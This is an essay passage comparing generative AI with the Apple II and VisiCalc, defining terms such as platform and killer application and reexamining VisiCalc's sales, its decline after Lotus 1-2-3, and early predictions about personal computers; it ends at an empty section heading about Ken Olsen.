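# Is Generative AI Like the Apple II and the Spreadsheet? Historical Analogies for a New Computing Platform

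## What the comparison says

Generative AI uses models trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or other material on request. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions and instructions. People who expect generative AI to change business often compare it with the personal computer. In 1977 several companies began selling ready-made personal computers, which then had few obvious business uses. Two years later VisiCalc, the first successful electronic spreadsheet, gave offices a reason to buy them. If generative AI follows the same course, today's doubts about its usefulness will eventually look as mistaken as doubts about the personal computer in 1978.

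### The machine, the program and the model

A personal computer is a computer built around a microprocessor (a processor on a single chip) for one user. Before about 1980, people often called it a microcomputer. Most computing then took place on large shared machines. In *Where Are the “Killer Apps” of AI?*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) recalls struggling to get time on a computer in an air-conditioned room behind glass that printed its answers on a teletype because it had no screen. People were excited to own a computer but less sure what to do with it. The Apple II, the Commodore PET and Radio Shack's TRS-80, all launched in 1977, could not easily exchange files with one another and had far less power than the shared machines. Jon Peddie Research's *The killer app* describes the early microcomputers as "a solution looking for a problem". AB magazine's *Fintech’s footprint*,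 written for accountants, says they were a hobby for enthusiasts until the spreadsheet arrived.

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells holding numbers, text or formulas, in which changing one cell updates those that depend on it. If a baker enters a new price for flour, the cost of each loaf and the profit for the year change at once. John Naughton's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* quotes a column by the economist Tim Harford, who explains that a spreadsheet was once a two-page spread in a paper ledger, whose rows and columns a clerk had to add up by hand. One correction could mean hours of further work. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston put that grid on the Apple II's screen, and their program went on sale as VisiCalc in October 1979.

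The newest of the three is harder to picture as a single product. ChatGPT and its rival Claude run on large language models, a kind of generative AI trained to predict text. The same model can draft a letter, explain a contract or write a computer program, and most people reach it through a web page or an app on a device they already own. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reports in *AI eats the world*, a set of slides he updates twice a year, that by May 2026 OpenAI was claiming more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, about 5% of them paying. By then many people were also using AI agents, which are language models set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Programmers were the first to use them in large numbers, with products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and agents for personal errands followed.

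| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1975 | The Altair 8800, a microcomputer sold mainly as a kit, appears |
| June 1977 | Apple starts selling the Apple II ready assembled |
| October 1979 | VisiCalc goes on sale for the Apple II |
| August 1981 | IBM, the leading maker of large computers, launches the IBM PC |
| January 1983 | Lotus 1-2-3, a faster and fuller spreadsheet, goes on sale for the IBM PC |
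| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2026 | AI agents are in wide use |

Lotus 1-2-3 belongs in the list because the business market for personal computers developed around the IBM PC more than around the Apple II. Solutions Review's *How Lotus 1–2–3 Changed the World* credits it with adding graphs, macros (recorded sequences of commands) and simple database functions to the spreadsheet, and quickly overtaking earlier programs.

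People sometimes use these dates to argue that generative AI is early, or that it is late, and the dates can support either view. VisiCalc came out two years and four months after the Apple II, and ChatGPT passed that age in the spring of 2025. But VisiCalc came out four years and nine months after the Altair, an age ChatGPT will not reach until August 2027. The history does not settle whether ChatGPT corresponds to the Altair kit or to the Apple II, a finished machine.

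### Platforms, killer applications and use cases

Much of the argument turns on a handful of terms, which people in the technology industry use loosely.

A platform is a technology on which others build products. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Greenstein, in *Mobile Computing*, define a computing platform as "a reconfigurable base of compatible components on which firms and users build applications". Apple, for example, makes the iPhone and its operating system, and thousands of outside developers write the apps. Those developers matter because a platform has little value to its users until someone has written applications for it. Language models fit the definition, since many companies now build products on models they rent from OpenAI or Anthropic, though people also use the models directly.

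In a platform shift, most new software, investment and companies move from one platform to another. Evans counts one every ten to fifteen years, from mainframes to personal computers, then to the web, then to smartphones, and now to generative AI. Microsoft's operating systems ran on nearly all the computers sold in the 1990s and early 2000s, but the company lost its dominance of the industry once phones outsold PCs, even though it still dominated the PC market.

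A killer application is a program so useful to some group that they buy the machine in order to run it. VisiCalc is the standard example, but nobody seems to have used the phrase when VisiCalc was new. The entry *killer app* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, traces the phrase to talk about Lotus 1-2-3 in the mid-1980s and adds that people applied it to VisiCalc retrospectively. The earliest printed example in Word Spy's dictionary entry, *killer app*, comes from the trade paper *PC Week* of 24 May 1988. (A page of computing anniversaries, *September 08*, dates another *PC Week* quotation to September 1987, but other references place that quotation in the same 1988 issue.) By any of these dates, VisiCalc's success had been well known for years before people called it a killer app.

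The 1988 article was about OS/2, a new operating system from IBM and Microsoft that had no killer application. Large companies were slow to adopt it. The columnist Jim Seymour reported a theory that they would wait until two or three programs appeared that ran only on OS/2 and were far better than anything on the older system. OS/2 never became the standard. People rarely mention it when they discuss killer applications today, which is an example of selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that were picked because of how they turned out.

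The definition also needs adjusting to fit generative AI. An accountant in 1979 had to buy an Apple II to run VisiCalc, whereas trying a chatbot usually costs nothing and requires no new machine. Jon Peddie Research did apply the term in its old sense, to "AI PCs" sold with a built-in assistant, and predicted that buyers would come to depend on the assistant as they do on the Internet. For most products, though, the closest equivalent to buying the machine is paying for a subscription or, for a company, signing a contract.

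A use case is a specific task, done by specific people, for which a tool is worth having. Evans points out in *Looking for AI use-cases* that recalculating a budget was a use case for accountants in 1979 but not for lawyers. A technology can therefore astonish people who have no use for it. Evans (2026) says in *AI, tools and transformation* that cheaper programming does not remove the difficulty of finding use cases, because somebody must still notice that a task could be done differently.

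The last term, general-purpose technology, comes from economics. It means a technology that is used across many industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in those industries. Factories of every kind adopted the electric motor, for example, and it improved for decades and made new machines and factory layouts possible. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) set out these three characteristics in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* and suggested that semiconductors and computers might be playing the same role in their own time. The third characteristic is the most demanding, because it requires research in the industries using the technology to become more productive as the technology improves. In 2025, the OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* concluded, from what it called early evidence, that generative AI appears to have all three.

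People who compare AI to general-purpose technologies are predicting a much larger change than people who compare it to earlier platform shifts. In The Knowledge Project interview *Benedict Evans*, Evans calls AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, but only that, and contrasts his view with that of people who liken it to electricity or the industrial revolution. The personal computer fits both comparisons, because it gave the software industry a new platform and, as part of computing in general, is a candidate for economists' list of general-purpose technologies.

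### Five claims

People use the comparison to support at least five claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The claims are largely independent. For example, generative AI could find its killer application and still destroy jobs, or it could follow a familiar adoption curve and never do much for productivity.

In arguments with sceptics, people most often use the comparison to claim that early dismissal is poor evidence of a technology's future. Many people once saw no point in a home or office computer. Evans mentions *Microphobia*, a 1982 book of cartoons that repeatedly joke about what to do with one. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Evans extends the point to AI's errors. Evans suggests that faulting a language model for imprecise retrieval of facts might be like asking whether an Apple II could stay running as reliably as a mainframe,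 which it could not, although it was important for other reasons.

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics, doubts that the faults of language models are like those of early software. Early versions of Word and VisiCalc had bugs, and a company that fixed its bugs could expect to sell more software. Karpf thinks language models may turn out more like microtargeted advertising, which he says has been a few years away from working properly since the 2000s. One story about a mistaken sceptic isn't enough to choose between these views. It would help to have a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases, including the forgotten ones. Finding it requires a record of past predictions that includes the products sceptics were right to dismiss.

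Another claim is that a killer application will settle whether generative AI is useful, as VisiCalc did for the Apple II. People who make this comparison disagree about which AI products correspond to which earlier software. In *The Rhymes of Tech History*, Battelle (2026) draws on his time as a young reporter covering office software in the late 1980s and suggests thinking of ChatGPT as word processing and Claude Code as spreadsheets. Four months later O'Reilly, who also lived through the period, compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to web browsers. He compared Claude Code and the other coding agents to BASIC, the simple programming language in which Bricklin wrote the first version of VisiCalc. He calls such tools "plumbing" and says the killer application for AI may not exist yet. Both are reasonable readings of the history, which suggests that history alone is not enough to identify the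 killer application. It would be more useful to know who bought the Apple II, for which program, and what paying customers use AI to do today.

Another claim is that adoption follows a known path. Evans says companies first use a new technology to do old things better, then find things that only the new technology makes possible, and sometimes end up redefining the business. O'Reilly describes the web as moving from astonishment to innovation to adoption. Neither attaches dates to these stages, and almost any successful technology will fit them in hindsight. A firmer test uses the adoption rate, the share of people or firms that use a technology, with a stated definition of use. The definition matters because some surveys count both someone who tried a chatbot once last month and someone who works with one all day as users, whereas a business that bought an Apple II in 1980 had at least spent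 money on it.

Claims about employment rely mainly on the example of accountants. O'Reilly remembers everyone predicting that VisiCalc would put accountants out of work, and Harford considers the spreadsheet as a possible example of automation that destroys jobs. The usual conclusion is that jobs change more often than they vanish. Evans makes this case with accountants in his slides, but he also includes elevator attendants, who were replaced by a button after Otis launched an automatic elevator in 1950. He explains the difference by saying that some jobs consist of a single task, but most do not. He may well be right, but two occupations cannot establish how often jobs change or vanish. Employment statistics can show how many people did each kind of work before and after, but they need to cover the bookkeepers and clerks who did the adding up as well as the accountants who read the totals.

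Finally, many economists expect productivity gains to arrive late. They have in mind the productivity paradox, the observation that computers spread widely in the 1970s and 1980s without a visible rise in measured productivity growth. Newport's *Beware of Productivity Paradoxes* notes that as late as 1991, an economist told the *New York Times* that white-collar productivity had stagnated despite heavy spending on computers. The OECD paper says that the gains from generative AI may not come at once either, but that the history of earlier general-purpose technologies is encouraging.

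This claim depends on what sort of technology generative AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour while people were adopting it, but afterward output stayed at the higher level and grew no faster than before. General-purpose technologies, such as the dynamo, and inventions that improve the process of inventing, such as the microscope, have longer-lasting effects on growth. A year later, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) still described the effect of generative AI on productivity as uncertain.

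Any claim that productivity gains are delayed is hard to test, because weak productivity figures today are consistent with both a late gain and no gain. Testing it requires measuring output per hour, but also explaining what delayed the gains from computers and determining whether the same cause is at work now.

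## How the Apple II came to be used in business

Apple did not plan to sell the Apple II to businesses. Its *Preliminary Confidential Offering Memorandum* (1977), written for possible investors a few months after the machine went on sale, defined the company's market as computers sold for "non-business uses". This excluded a computer that tracked stock for a hardware store but included one on which a doctor kept notes about diagnoses at home. Three years later, Apple told investors that people used its computers in business, education, science, engineering and the home. VisiCalc usually gets the credit for the change. The companies' records support part of that account, but not some of the numbers that people quote with it.

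### What the first machines were for

Apple's managers divided their market into hobbyists, video-game players, owners of programmable calculators, schools and households. They hoped households would eventually make the market large, and they listed benefits of a home computer that ranged from better financial decisions to protection from fire, less pollution and more family interaction. But they wrote that most of the people they hoped to sell a computer to in 1980 did not have "even the slightest desire to purchase one today". In their experience, it took at least two hours of one-to-one discussion to convince "Joe Average" that he needed a computer.

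Of these groups, the owners of programmable calculators were probably the most like VisiCalc's later customers, because they already paid for a machine that could repeat a calculation with new numbers. Apple estimated that people would spend more than $100 million on such calculators in 1977. It decided against a major effort to win over these buyers because the Apple II was too big to replace a pocket calculator.

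Apple and Radio Shack advertised their early personal computers for many different uses. According to *The Useful Personal Computer*, a chapter of an online history of technology, Apple's first advertisement invited readers to play Pong, teach their children arithmetic, manage household finances, chart the stock market and index recipes. Radio Shack advertised the TRS-80 for personal finances, teaching, "kitchen computations" and, unlike Apple, small-business accounting.

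Few of these uses could compete with what people already had. A TRS-80 cost about $600, and planning a monthly budget was easier with a $15 pocket calculator and a sheet of paper. Buyers also had to write most of their own programs, because shops sold very little software. A basic Apple II had four kilobytes of memory, enough for about four thousand characters of text, and most owners stored their programs on audio cassettes. Dan Fylstra, who later published VisiCalc, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dan Fylstra* (2004) that reliable software cassettes were hard to make.

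Before VisiCalc went on sale, microcomputers were already useful for writing, and some companies were aiming machines and software at offices. Michael Shrayer, a semi-retired film worker in Los Angeles, released a word processor called Electric Pencil in December 1976. He wrote it because he found typing manuals for his other programs tedious. Hobbyists' computers had no common way of connecting to screens, printers and disk drives, so he had to produce dozens of versions. WordStar, a more capable program priced at $495, followed in 1979. Radio Shack announced a business computer, the TRS-80 Model II, in May 1979 and began shipping it that October. It had a built-in disk drive and a starting price of $3,450. It never sold well, but small businesses made do with the cheaper original TRS-80.

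### One grid in place of three steps

Dan Bricklin worked on word processing before he turned to calculation. In Safari Books Online's *The VisiCalc Story*, he recalls working on typesetting and word-processing systems at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a maker of mid-sized computers, and then on cash registers for fast-food restaurants, before he entered Harvard Business School in 1977. People using a word processor saw each correction on the screen at once, but to calculate on a computer they usually had to prepare the data, write a program, run it and then read the results.

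Bricklin's idea was to put the input, the calculation and the output in the same place. A cell in his grid that held a formula showed the result, and when the user moved the cursor to that cell, a separate line on the screen showed the formula. He took the grid from the paper ledgers he used at business school and the separate line from a typesetting machine.

For example, suppose a shop has a five-line monthly budget. Its goods cost 60% of what it charges for them, its staff earn a 5% commission on sales, and its rent is fixed. The owner wants to know what happens if sales fall from $20,000 to $16,000.

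| Cell | Line | What the owner types | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Sales | 20000, then 16000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| B2 | Cost of goods | .6*B1 | $12,000 | $9,600 |
| B3 | Rent | 3000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| B4 | Commission | .05*B1 | $1,000 | $800 |
| B5 | Profit | +B1-B2-B3-B4 | $4,000 | $2,600 |

On paper, she crosses out the sales figure, does two multiplications and three subtractions, and writes in new figures for the cost of goods, the commission and the profit. A plan for the year has twelve such columns, and she may want to try several sales figures.

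In BASIC, she first has to write a program that calculates and prints each line. After that, she can quickly change the sales figure by retyping the instruction that sets it and typing RUN. With a budget this small, that takes only one more command than VisiCalc. Most of the extra work is in learning the language and revising the program. To add a line for advertising, she has to write new instructions to calculate and print it, then run the program again to check that they work.

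In VisiCalc, she moves the cursor to B1, types 16000 and presses Return. The program recalculates the other cells, and she sees that a 20% fall in sales cuts profit by 35%, because the rent has stayed the same. She still has to change the profit formula when she adds a line, but she sees the effect immediately. Fylstra's company, Personal Software, used questions like this to sell the program. In its first advertisement, the company asked what would happen if sales dropped 20% in March.

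Early versions of VisiCalc recalculated cells in a fixed order, such as from the top of a column to the bottom, even when a formula depended on cells further down. The shop's budget works because profit comes last. If the owner moves profit to the top, VisiCalc calculates it first, using the new sales figure of $16,000 but the old cost of goods and commission. It shows a profit of zero, then updates the costs. To see the correct figure of $2,600, she has to make the program recalculate a second time. Lotus 1-2-3 later avoided the problem by using the formulas to determine which cells to calculate first.

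Some businesses already used computers for financial planning before 1979. *VisiCorp 1978-1984* (Rumelt, 2003) compares VisiCalc with the financial modelling languages available on larger computers. These languages cost $20,000 or more, and users had to learn them as they would a programming language. Employees of large firms could also ask their data-processing department for an analysis, while small businesses mostly went without. VisiCalc cost $99.50, and its users did not think of typing a formula as programming.

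### Luck, memory prices and a spare computer

Bricklin built his first prototype on a large shared computer at Harvard. He planned to turn it into a product for DEC's PDT-11, a $5,000 terminal that could do some computing of its own, rather than for the Apple II. A finance professor who thought planners already had enough software suggested that he talk to Fylstra, a recent graduate who was publishing games from his apartment.

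Fylstra had three microcomputers. The Commodore PET spent all day copying cassettes for customers, and the TRS-80 did the accounts, so he lent Bricklin the Apple II. Fylstra had bought it directly from Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, at a discount.

Fylstra told the Computer History Museum that the choice of the Apple II was deliberate. He and Bricklin both admired the machine's design and documentation. Apple sold through independent computer stores, where Personal Software already had customers for its games, while reaching TRS-80 owners through shops required a deal with Radio Shack. Fylstra also expected Apple to be the only company able to deliver disk drives in large numbers.

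In a student report of mid-1977, Fylstra called the PET the better bet for independent software and did not mention the Apple II, which he says was too new. By the autumn of 1978 he had sales data. Fylstra (2004), in *The Creation and Destruction of VisiCalc*, says that the Apple versions of his games were gaining ground, as were the ComputerLand stores that sold Apple's machines. Bricklin could start immediately because a spare Apple II was available. The disk drive and the dealers were good reasons to stay with Apple, and might have led the two men to choose it even without the spare computer.

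VisiCalc's timing mattered at least as much as the loan. According to the Computer History Museum's *Software*, the program did not fit into 16 kilobytes of memory and needed the more expensive 32-kilobyte Apple II. Memory prices fell nearly fourfold between 1977 and 1979, and in June 1979 Apple released the Apple II Plus, which had 16 kilobytes for the same price as the original with four. If Bricklin had finished the same program in 1977, very few people could have run it.

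It is harder to say what would have happened without him. Fylstra heard years later that imitations had appeared within six months of VisiCalc's launch, but the people who wrote them had seen VisiCalc or at least heard of it. The imitations show that a competent programmer could copy a spreadsheet quickly, but it is unclear how soon somebody else would have thought of one.

Bob Frankston, a friend of Bricklin's from MIT, wrote the finished program. In *Implementing VisiCalc*, he dates the work from November 1978 to October 1979. He and Bricklin formed a company, Software Arts, and Personal Software agreed to sell the program and pay them 35.7% of its revenue from direct sales.

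Fylstra and his partner, Peter Jennings, meanwhile prepared stores to sell VisiCalc. They had 500 or 600 dealers before the launch, and Fylstra showed the program on a large screen at meetings of store managers, who gasped when he changed one number and the others changed too. He also supplied a demonstration that ran by itself, so that salespeople who knew little about budgeting could still sell the program. In *VisiCalc 1979*, Jennings recalls asking industry figures that May what to charge and getting answers from $25 to $400, mostly near the low end.

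### How many people bought an Apple II for VisiCalc?

Some people certainly bought Apple computers to run VisiCalc. Before VisiCalc came out for the TRS-80, Jennings visited Tandy, which owned Radio Shack, and found Apple computers on the desks of managers who had bought them to run VisiCalc for budgeting and planning. This is unusually good evidence, because Tandy's managers had good reason to use their own company's computer. The Wall Street Journal (2019) quotes a 1984 *PC Magazine* article in which customers came into shops for VisiCalc "and something to run it on".

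It is less clear how often this happened. According to an estimate that has circulated since at least 1999, more than 25% of the Apple IIs sold in 1979 were bought to run VisiCalc. This estimate can be checked against the sales figures in Jennings's *VisiCalc 1979*. Personal Software shipped the first copy on 17 October 1979. On the most likely reading of Jennings's table, it sold 1,293 copies in October, 1,077 in November, 1,888 in December, 1,903 in January, 785 in February and 687 in March, for a total of 4,258 copies in 1979 and 7,633 in the first six months.

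The usual figure for Apple's sales in 1979 is about 35,000 machines. A quarter of that is 8,750, more than twice the number of VisiCalc copies sold. Even if every copy had led to the purchase of an Apple II, VisiCalc would account for only 12% of the machines.

The dates are also a problem, because the 35,000 appears to be a count for Apple's fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 1979, before VisiCalc was on sale. Apple reported its revenue for each period in a December 1980 filing, which the US securities regulator, the SEC (2018), later released. Net sales in fiscal 1979 were $47.9 million, or about $1,370 for each of the 35,000 machines. Dividing Apple's later sales revenue by $1,370 gives a rough count of the machines it sold after VisiCalc came out.

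| Quarter | Apple's net sales | Apple IIs sold (estimate) | VisiCalc copies sold | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1979 | $19.5 million | 14,000 | 4,258 | 30% |
| January–March 1980 | $23.5 million | 17,000 | 3,375 | 20% |

The last column assumes that every copy went to someone buying an Apple II to run the program, but some went to people who already owned one. Rumelt says that dealers found existing owners enthusiastic about a useful program that was not a game. The 25% estimate could therefore be right for the last quarter of 1979 only if more than four in five copies led to the sale of a new machine. It cannot be right for the whole year unless Jennings's figures are badly incomplete.

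Rumelt's own account gives some reason to wonder about that. He puts Personal Software's 1979 revenue at $882,000, "almost all from VisiCalc". But 4,258 copies at full price would have brought in about $424,000, and dealers paid less than full price. The rest more likely came from games. By the spring of 1979, Personal Software had sold more than 50,000 copies of MicroChess, a chess program that Jennings wrote. Dividing the whole $882,000 by $99.50 gives about 8,900 copies, which is about 25% of 35,000. Somebody may have arrived at the estimate that way, although the match could be a coincidence.

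Rumelt dates the sale of VisiCalc's 100,000th copy to the spring of 1981. The reference publisher EBSCO says VisiCalc had sold more than 100,000 copies by late 1979, but that cannot be right. The program then ran only on the Apple II, and by the estimate above Apple had sold about 55,000 of those by the end of that year.

Apple was also growing quickly before VisiCalc went on sale. Its net sales rose sixfold, from $7.9 million in fiscal 1978 to $47.9 million in fiscal 1979, then more than doubled to $117.1 million in fiscal 1980, the first year VisiCalc was available. Apple's managers attributed the 1979 rise partly to the new disk drive, software and accessories from other companies, and sales to schools.

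VisiCalc's sales took off later than popular accounts say. Personal Software had sold 100,000 copies by the spring of 1981, so it must have averaged about 7,000 a month after March 1980, roughly ten times its sales in that month. Its revenue also jumped, from $3.7 million in 1980 to about $14 million from VisiCalc alone in 1981.

Apple had sold about 131,000 Apple IIs by 31 October 1980, according to the SEC filing. *The Useful Personal Computer* gives 130,000 for September, but that date is probably too early, because Apple was by then selling perhaps 10,000 a month. If sales continued at that rate, Apple had sold about 180,000 by the following spring, and customers had bought slightly more than one copy of VisiCalc for every two Apple IIs. Some of those copies ran on other computers, but perhaps half of Apple II owners had bought the program, which is a very large success. The killer-application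 story fits 1980 and 1981 much better than 1979.

The most quoted figure is that small businesses bought 90% of Apple IIs. It comes from a 1985 interview with *Byte* magazine, which Rumelt reproduces. Steve Wozniak, who designed the machine, said that after VisiCalc "it was perceived that 90 percent" of sales were going to small businesses. He was reporting an impression and gave no count. He also credited Apple's success to both VisiCalc and the floppy disk. And a small business might have bought an Apple II to write letters or keep accounts rather than to run VisiCalc.

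### The IBM PC, Lotus 1-2-3 and the end of VisiCalc

VisiCalc's largest market was the IBM PC. While the PC was still a secret, IBM chose Personal Software as one of three companies to develop programs for it. VisiCalc was one of the few programs available when the PC went on sale in August 1981, and IBM's managers already knew how to use VisiCalc. Fylstra says that the IBM version earned far more than any other version.

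VisiCalc for the IBM PC was nearly the same program that Apple owners had bought two years earlier. The PC could have 256 kilobytes of memory, but VisiCalc could use only 64. Users could not give columns different widths or draw charts. Jennings had filled a sheet of paper with features for the next version on the day the first copies shipped in 1979, and most of them were still missing.

Part of the reason was that Software Arts wrote VisiCalc but another company, Personal Software, sold it. Personal Software, which renamed itself VisiCorp in 1982, heard complaints from customers and dealers, but Software Arts decided what to work on. Software Arts' royalties were rising fast without new features, and it spent its time moving VisiCalc to other computers and developing new products. Fylstra recalls that a manager who visited Software Arts, which by then had more than 100 employees, met only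 two or three junior engineers working on VisiCalc.

Mitch Kapor knew what VisiCalc lacked because he had been its product manager, and Jennings and Fylstra had given him their lists of improvements. He left VisiCalc's publisher at the end of 1980. He later sold it the rights to two programs he had written for it, for $1.2 million, and used the money to found Lotus. The publisher's managers also asked for first refusal on any other software he developed. Kapor would not give up control of a new kind of spreadsheet he was planning, and the managers let him keep it because they already had a spreadsheet.

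Lotus shipped 1-2-3 in January 1983. Kapor's partner, Jonathan Sachs, had written it to run fast on the IBM PC. It could open VisiCalc files and accepted most of VisiCalc's commands, so people who switched lost little of what they had built or learned. By March it was the best-selling business program. VisiCalc's revenue had peaked in January.

VisiCorp had put its hopes in VisiOn, a system of windows controlled with a mouse, and spent more than $10 million on it. VisiOn came out in December 1983 and required a hard disk, which few people had. A complete system, including the computer, cost about $7,500. Reviewers admired the engineering, but customers who compared it with 1-2-3 found it slow.

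The two companies behind VisiCalc were by then in court. VisiCorp sued Software Arts in September 1983, accusing it of failing to deliver new versions. Software Arts countersued, announced in February 1984 that it was ending their agreement, and offered VisiCalc directly to the public for about $99. Dealers were paying VisiCorp $120 a copy, and many stopped selling the program and recommended 1-2-3 instead. The companies settled in September 1984. In 1985 Lotus bought the assets of Software Arts and stopped selling VisiCalc.

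The people involved disagree about what killed VisiCalc. Fylstra largely blames the $99 offer, which he calls "anti-marketing". Ed Esber, who ran VisiCorp's marketing, replied that the quarrel between the companies was a symptom, and that the real causes were a badly chosen president and the decision to let Kapor leave with the right to build a competing spreadsheet. In a comment that Rumelt quotes, Esber blamed "Lotus 1-2-3 or the lack of a better VisiCalc". The dates partly support his view of the quarrel. VisiCalc's revenue began to fall in early 1983, about eight months before the lawsuit and a year before the $99 offer, so the quarrel may have hastened the decline but did not start it.

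VisiCalc had led its market for a little over three years. Offices kept using spreadsheets, but increasingly with software and computers from other companies. Someone who correctly predicted in 1979 that spreadsheets would bring microcomputers into business could still have lost money by investing in the first company to sell a spreadsheet program.

### What one case can show about cause

Fylstra has always resisted the idea that VisiCalc made the Apple II a success. He compares its success to a tripod, whose legs were the software, the computer and the shops, and he thinks the business would have failed if any one of them had been missing. He had an interest in saying so, since the shops were his own contribution. But the history of VisiCalc on other computers supports his view that the program alone was not enough. Software Arts soon produced versions for the Commodore PET and the Atari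 800, which used the same processor as the Apple II, and neither computer became an important business machine.

VisiCalc was also not the only reason to buy a microcomputer. MicroChess sold more than six times as many copies by the spring of 1979 as VisiCalc did in its first six months, though MicroChess came out earlier and, thanks to Radio Shack, was sold in many more shops. Jennings, who worked on both products, calls both killer apps.

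In *The Apple II Age* (2023), the historian Laine Nooney argues that the personal computer's place in ordinary life depended on circumstances that could have been different. In Nooney's account, manufacturers, investors, magazines and software publishers built the market while they were still working out what to sell, rather than responding to existing public demand. The book centres on five programs: VisiCalc; Mystery House, an adventure game with pictures; Locksmith, which copied copy-protected disks; The Print Shop, which made greeting cards and banners; and Snooper Troops, an educational detective game. A history that includes only VisiCalc leaves out the buyers of the other four, who had little in common with an analyst preparing a budget.

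Nooney's approach also broadens the question from why financial analysts bought the Apple II to why millions of people came to own computers. VisiCalc largely explains the analysts' purchases, but it is only one of several reasons for the wider adoption, and it explains little about families who wanted games or something educational for their children.

The example of the managers at Tandy shows that one program can lead people to buy a computer they would otherwise have had no reason to own, and VisiCalc's sales show that this can happen on a large scale within two years. It is much harder to say how the Apple II would have done without VisiCalc. Apple's quarterly sales grew faster in the spring and summer of 1980, at about the time VisiCalc's sales must have taken off, but Apple's accounts alone can't separate VisiCalc's effect from other causes. In March, Apple had dismissed its distributors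 and begun selling directly to shops, at higher prices than the distributors had paid, and it told investors that the change had moved some sales from one quarter to the next. Memory was also getting cheaper, and other companies were releasing more software.

One success also can't show how often a new kind of computer gets a program like VisiCalc, since people study the Apple II because it got one. In his 1977 report, Fylstra also discussed a computer from Heath, a company known for electronics kits, that used a processor from DEC. He believed the machine could be a winner because he thought so highly of DEC's technology. It never became a serious competitor, and when an interviewer brought up the report in 2004, Fylstra could no longer say why.

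## What sceptics and enthusiasts predicted

An old prediction is good evidence only if somebody recorded it, with a date, before the outcome was clear. People wrote down many of the best-known predictions about personal computers only years later, often to laugh at whoever had been wrong.

### Objections that were true at the time

Dan Bricklin kept a dated notebook while he was planning VisiCalc. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston* (2004), he goes through his notes of a talk on 27 September 1978, before the program existed, with Barbara Jackson, who taught financial forecasting at Harvard Business School. She reasonably warned him that his competition was "the back of the envelope", because senior executives did not do this kind of work. She also gave him good advice, repeatedly telling him to make the program simpler. She did not know at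 what price many people would buy it, but she was sure there would be some demand.

Anyone who said in 1977 that an ordinary family had no use for an Apple II was also right. Apple's first advertisement showed a couple in a suburban kitchen, but buyers still had to write most programs themselves. As *The Useful Personal Computer* points out, the machine was not yet a home appliance that anyone could use.

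In large companies, the data-processing departments that ran the shared computers were more worried about control. Business Week's *Discovering a vast potential market* (1980) reported that they wanted to control all computing in the company, so managers disguised personal computers on purchase orders as "electronic typewriters" or "office equipment". A manager at a film studio waited six months for a program to track his department's work, then gave up and spent $2,500 of his own money on an Apple and some software. He said the result worked, though it was much less sophisticated than what the data-processing staff would have built.

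In *Managing Microcomputers*, Hannah Blank, a vice-president of Chase Manhattan Bank, explained that financial analysts and others outside data processing were beginning to decide how the company used microcomputers. She said this could threaten the control that data-processing managers regarded as their right and responsibility.

At first these managers stood to lose little of their existing work. The newsletter EDP Analyzer's *Some Users Want Their Own Computers* (1982) had found no case of a company moving work off its mainframe, apart from checking input data and printing output. At Westinghouse, for example, three regional sales managers had been receiving monthly reports five inches thick and often needed several days to find their figures. Their division bought a microcomputer that fetched the data from the corporate mainframe and produced the reports locally.

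Some executives disliked the keyboard because they typed badly or because typing looked like clerical work. Time's *The Computer Moves In* mentions two who reportedly refused to read computer printouts until a secretary had retyped them as memos. But EDP Analyzer reported in 1982 that personal computers were already becoming status symbols.

People often add to these stories that the room was nearly empty for VisiCalc's first conference talk. Bob Frankston gave the talk in June 1979, at a side event for personal computers at the National Computer Conference in New York. In *Visicalc'79* (Bricklin and Frankston, 1984), Frankston recalls an audience of about 30, mostly friends and relatives. Boyd quotes Bricklin's count of twenty friends and family and two "real" attendees. The organisers left Frankston's paper out of the published proceedings.

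The empty room is better evidence that computer professionals paid little attention to personal computers in general than that they had considered VisiCalc and rejected it. Most of those at the conference had probably never heard of the program, which would not go on sale for another four months. Three years later, personal computers were a major part of the conference, and Frankston ran that part.

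### Objections about the future

Charles Kelso was the Harvard finance professor who sent Bricklin to Fylstra. According to Fylstra, Kelso knew of PLAN and FINPLAN, financial modelling programs that customers used on large shared computers, and felt that they already served the market well. He apparently expected Fylstra to agree. Fylstra wrote this 26 years later about a conversation he had not heard, and "apparently" is his word. If the account is right, Kelso correctly described the choices open to a large firm in 1978 but wrongly assumed that a much cheaper program would reach only the same customers.

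The clearest wrong forecast came from Ken Olsen, the president of DEC, which sold computers that several people used at once. He predicted that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files and to have more than one person on the system. Users did want both, but companies met the need by connecting personal computers to one another, and kept buying them. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found the quotation in a search result from a 1983 issue of Business Week but had not yet checked it on paper.

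Other cautious forecasts came true. In December 1980, Business Week reported that analysts did not expect a mass market for home computers before 1985, mainly because there was so little useful software. If anything, the analysts were too optimistic, since the US Census Bureau found a computer in only about 8% of households in 1984 and 15% in 1989.

The data-processing managers were partly right too. *A Perspective for the CEO*, from the same volume as Blank's chapter, warned that one person's work on a microcomputer could grow into a system that a whole department relied on, without the necessary controls. In 2013 JPMorgan Chase, the successor to Blank's bank, published a report on a trading loss of about $6 billion. One of its risk models had run on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had copied and pasted the data. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The warning was an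 argument for controls, and companies went on using spreadsheets.

### What Ken Olsen said about home computers

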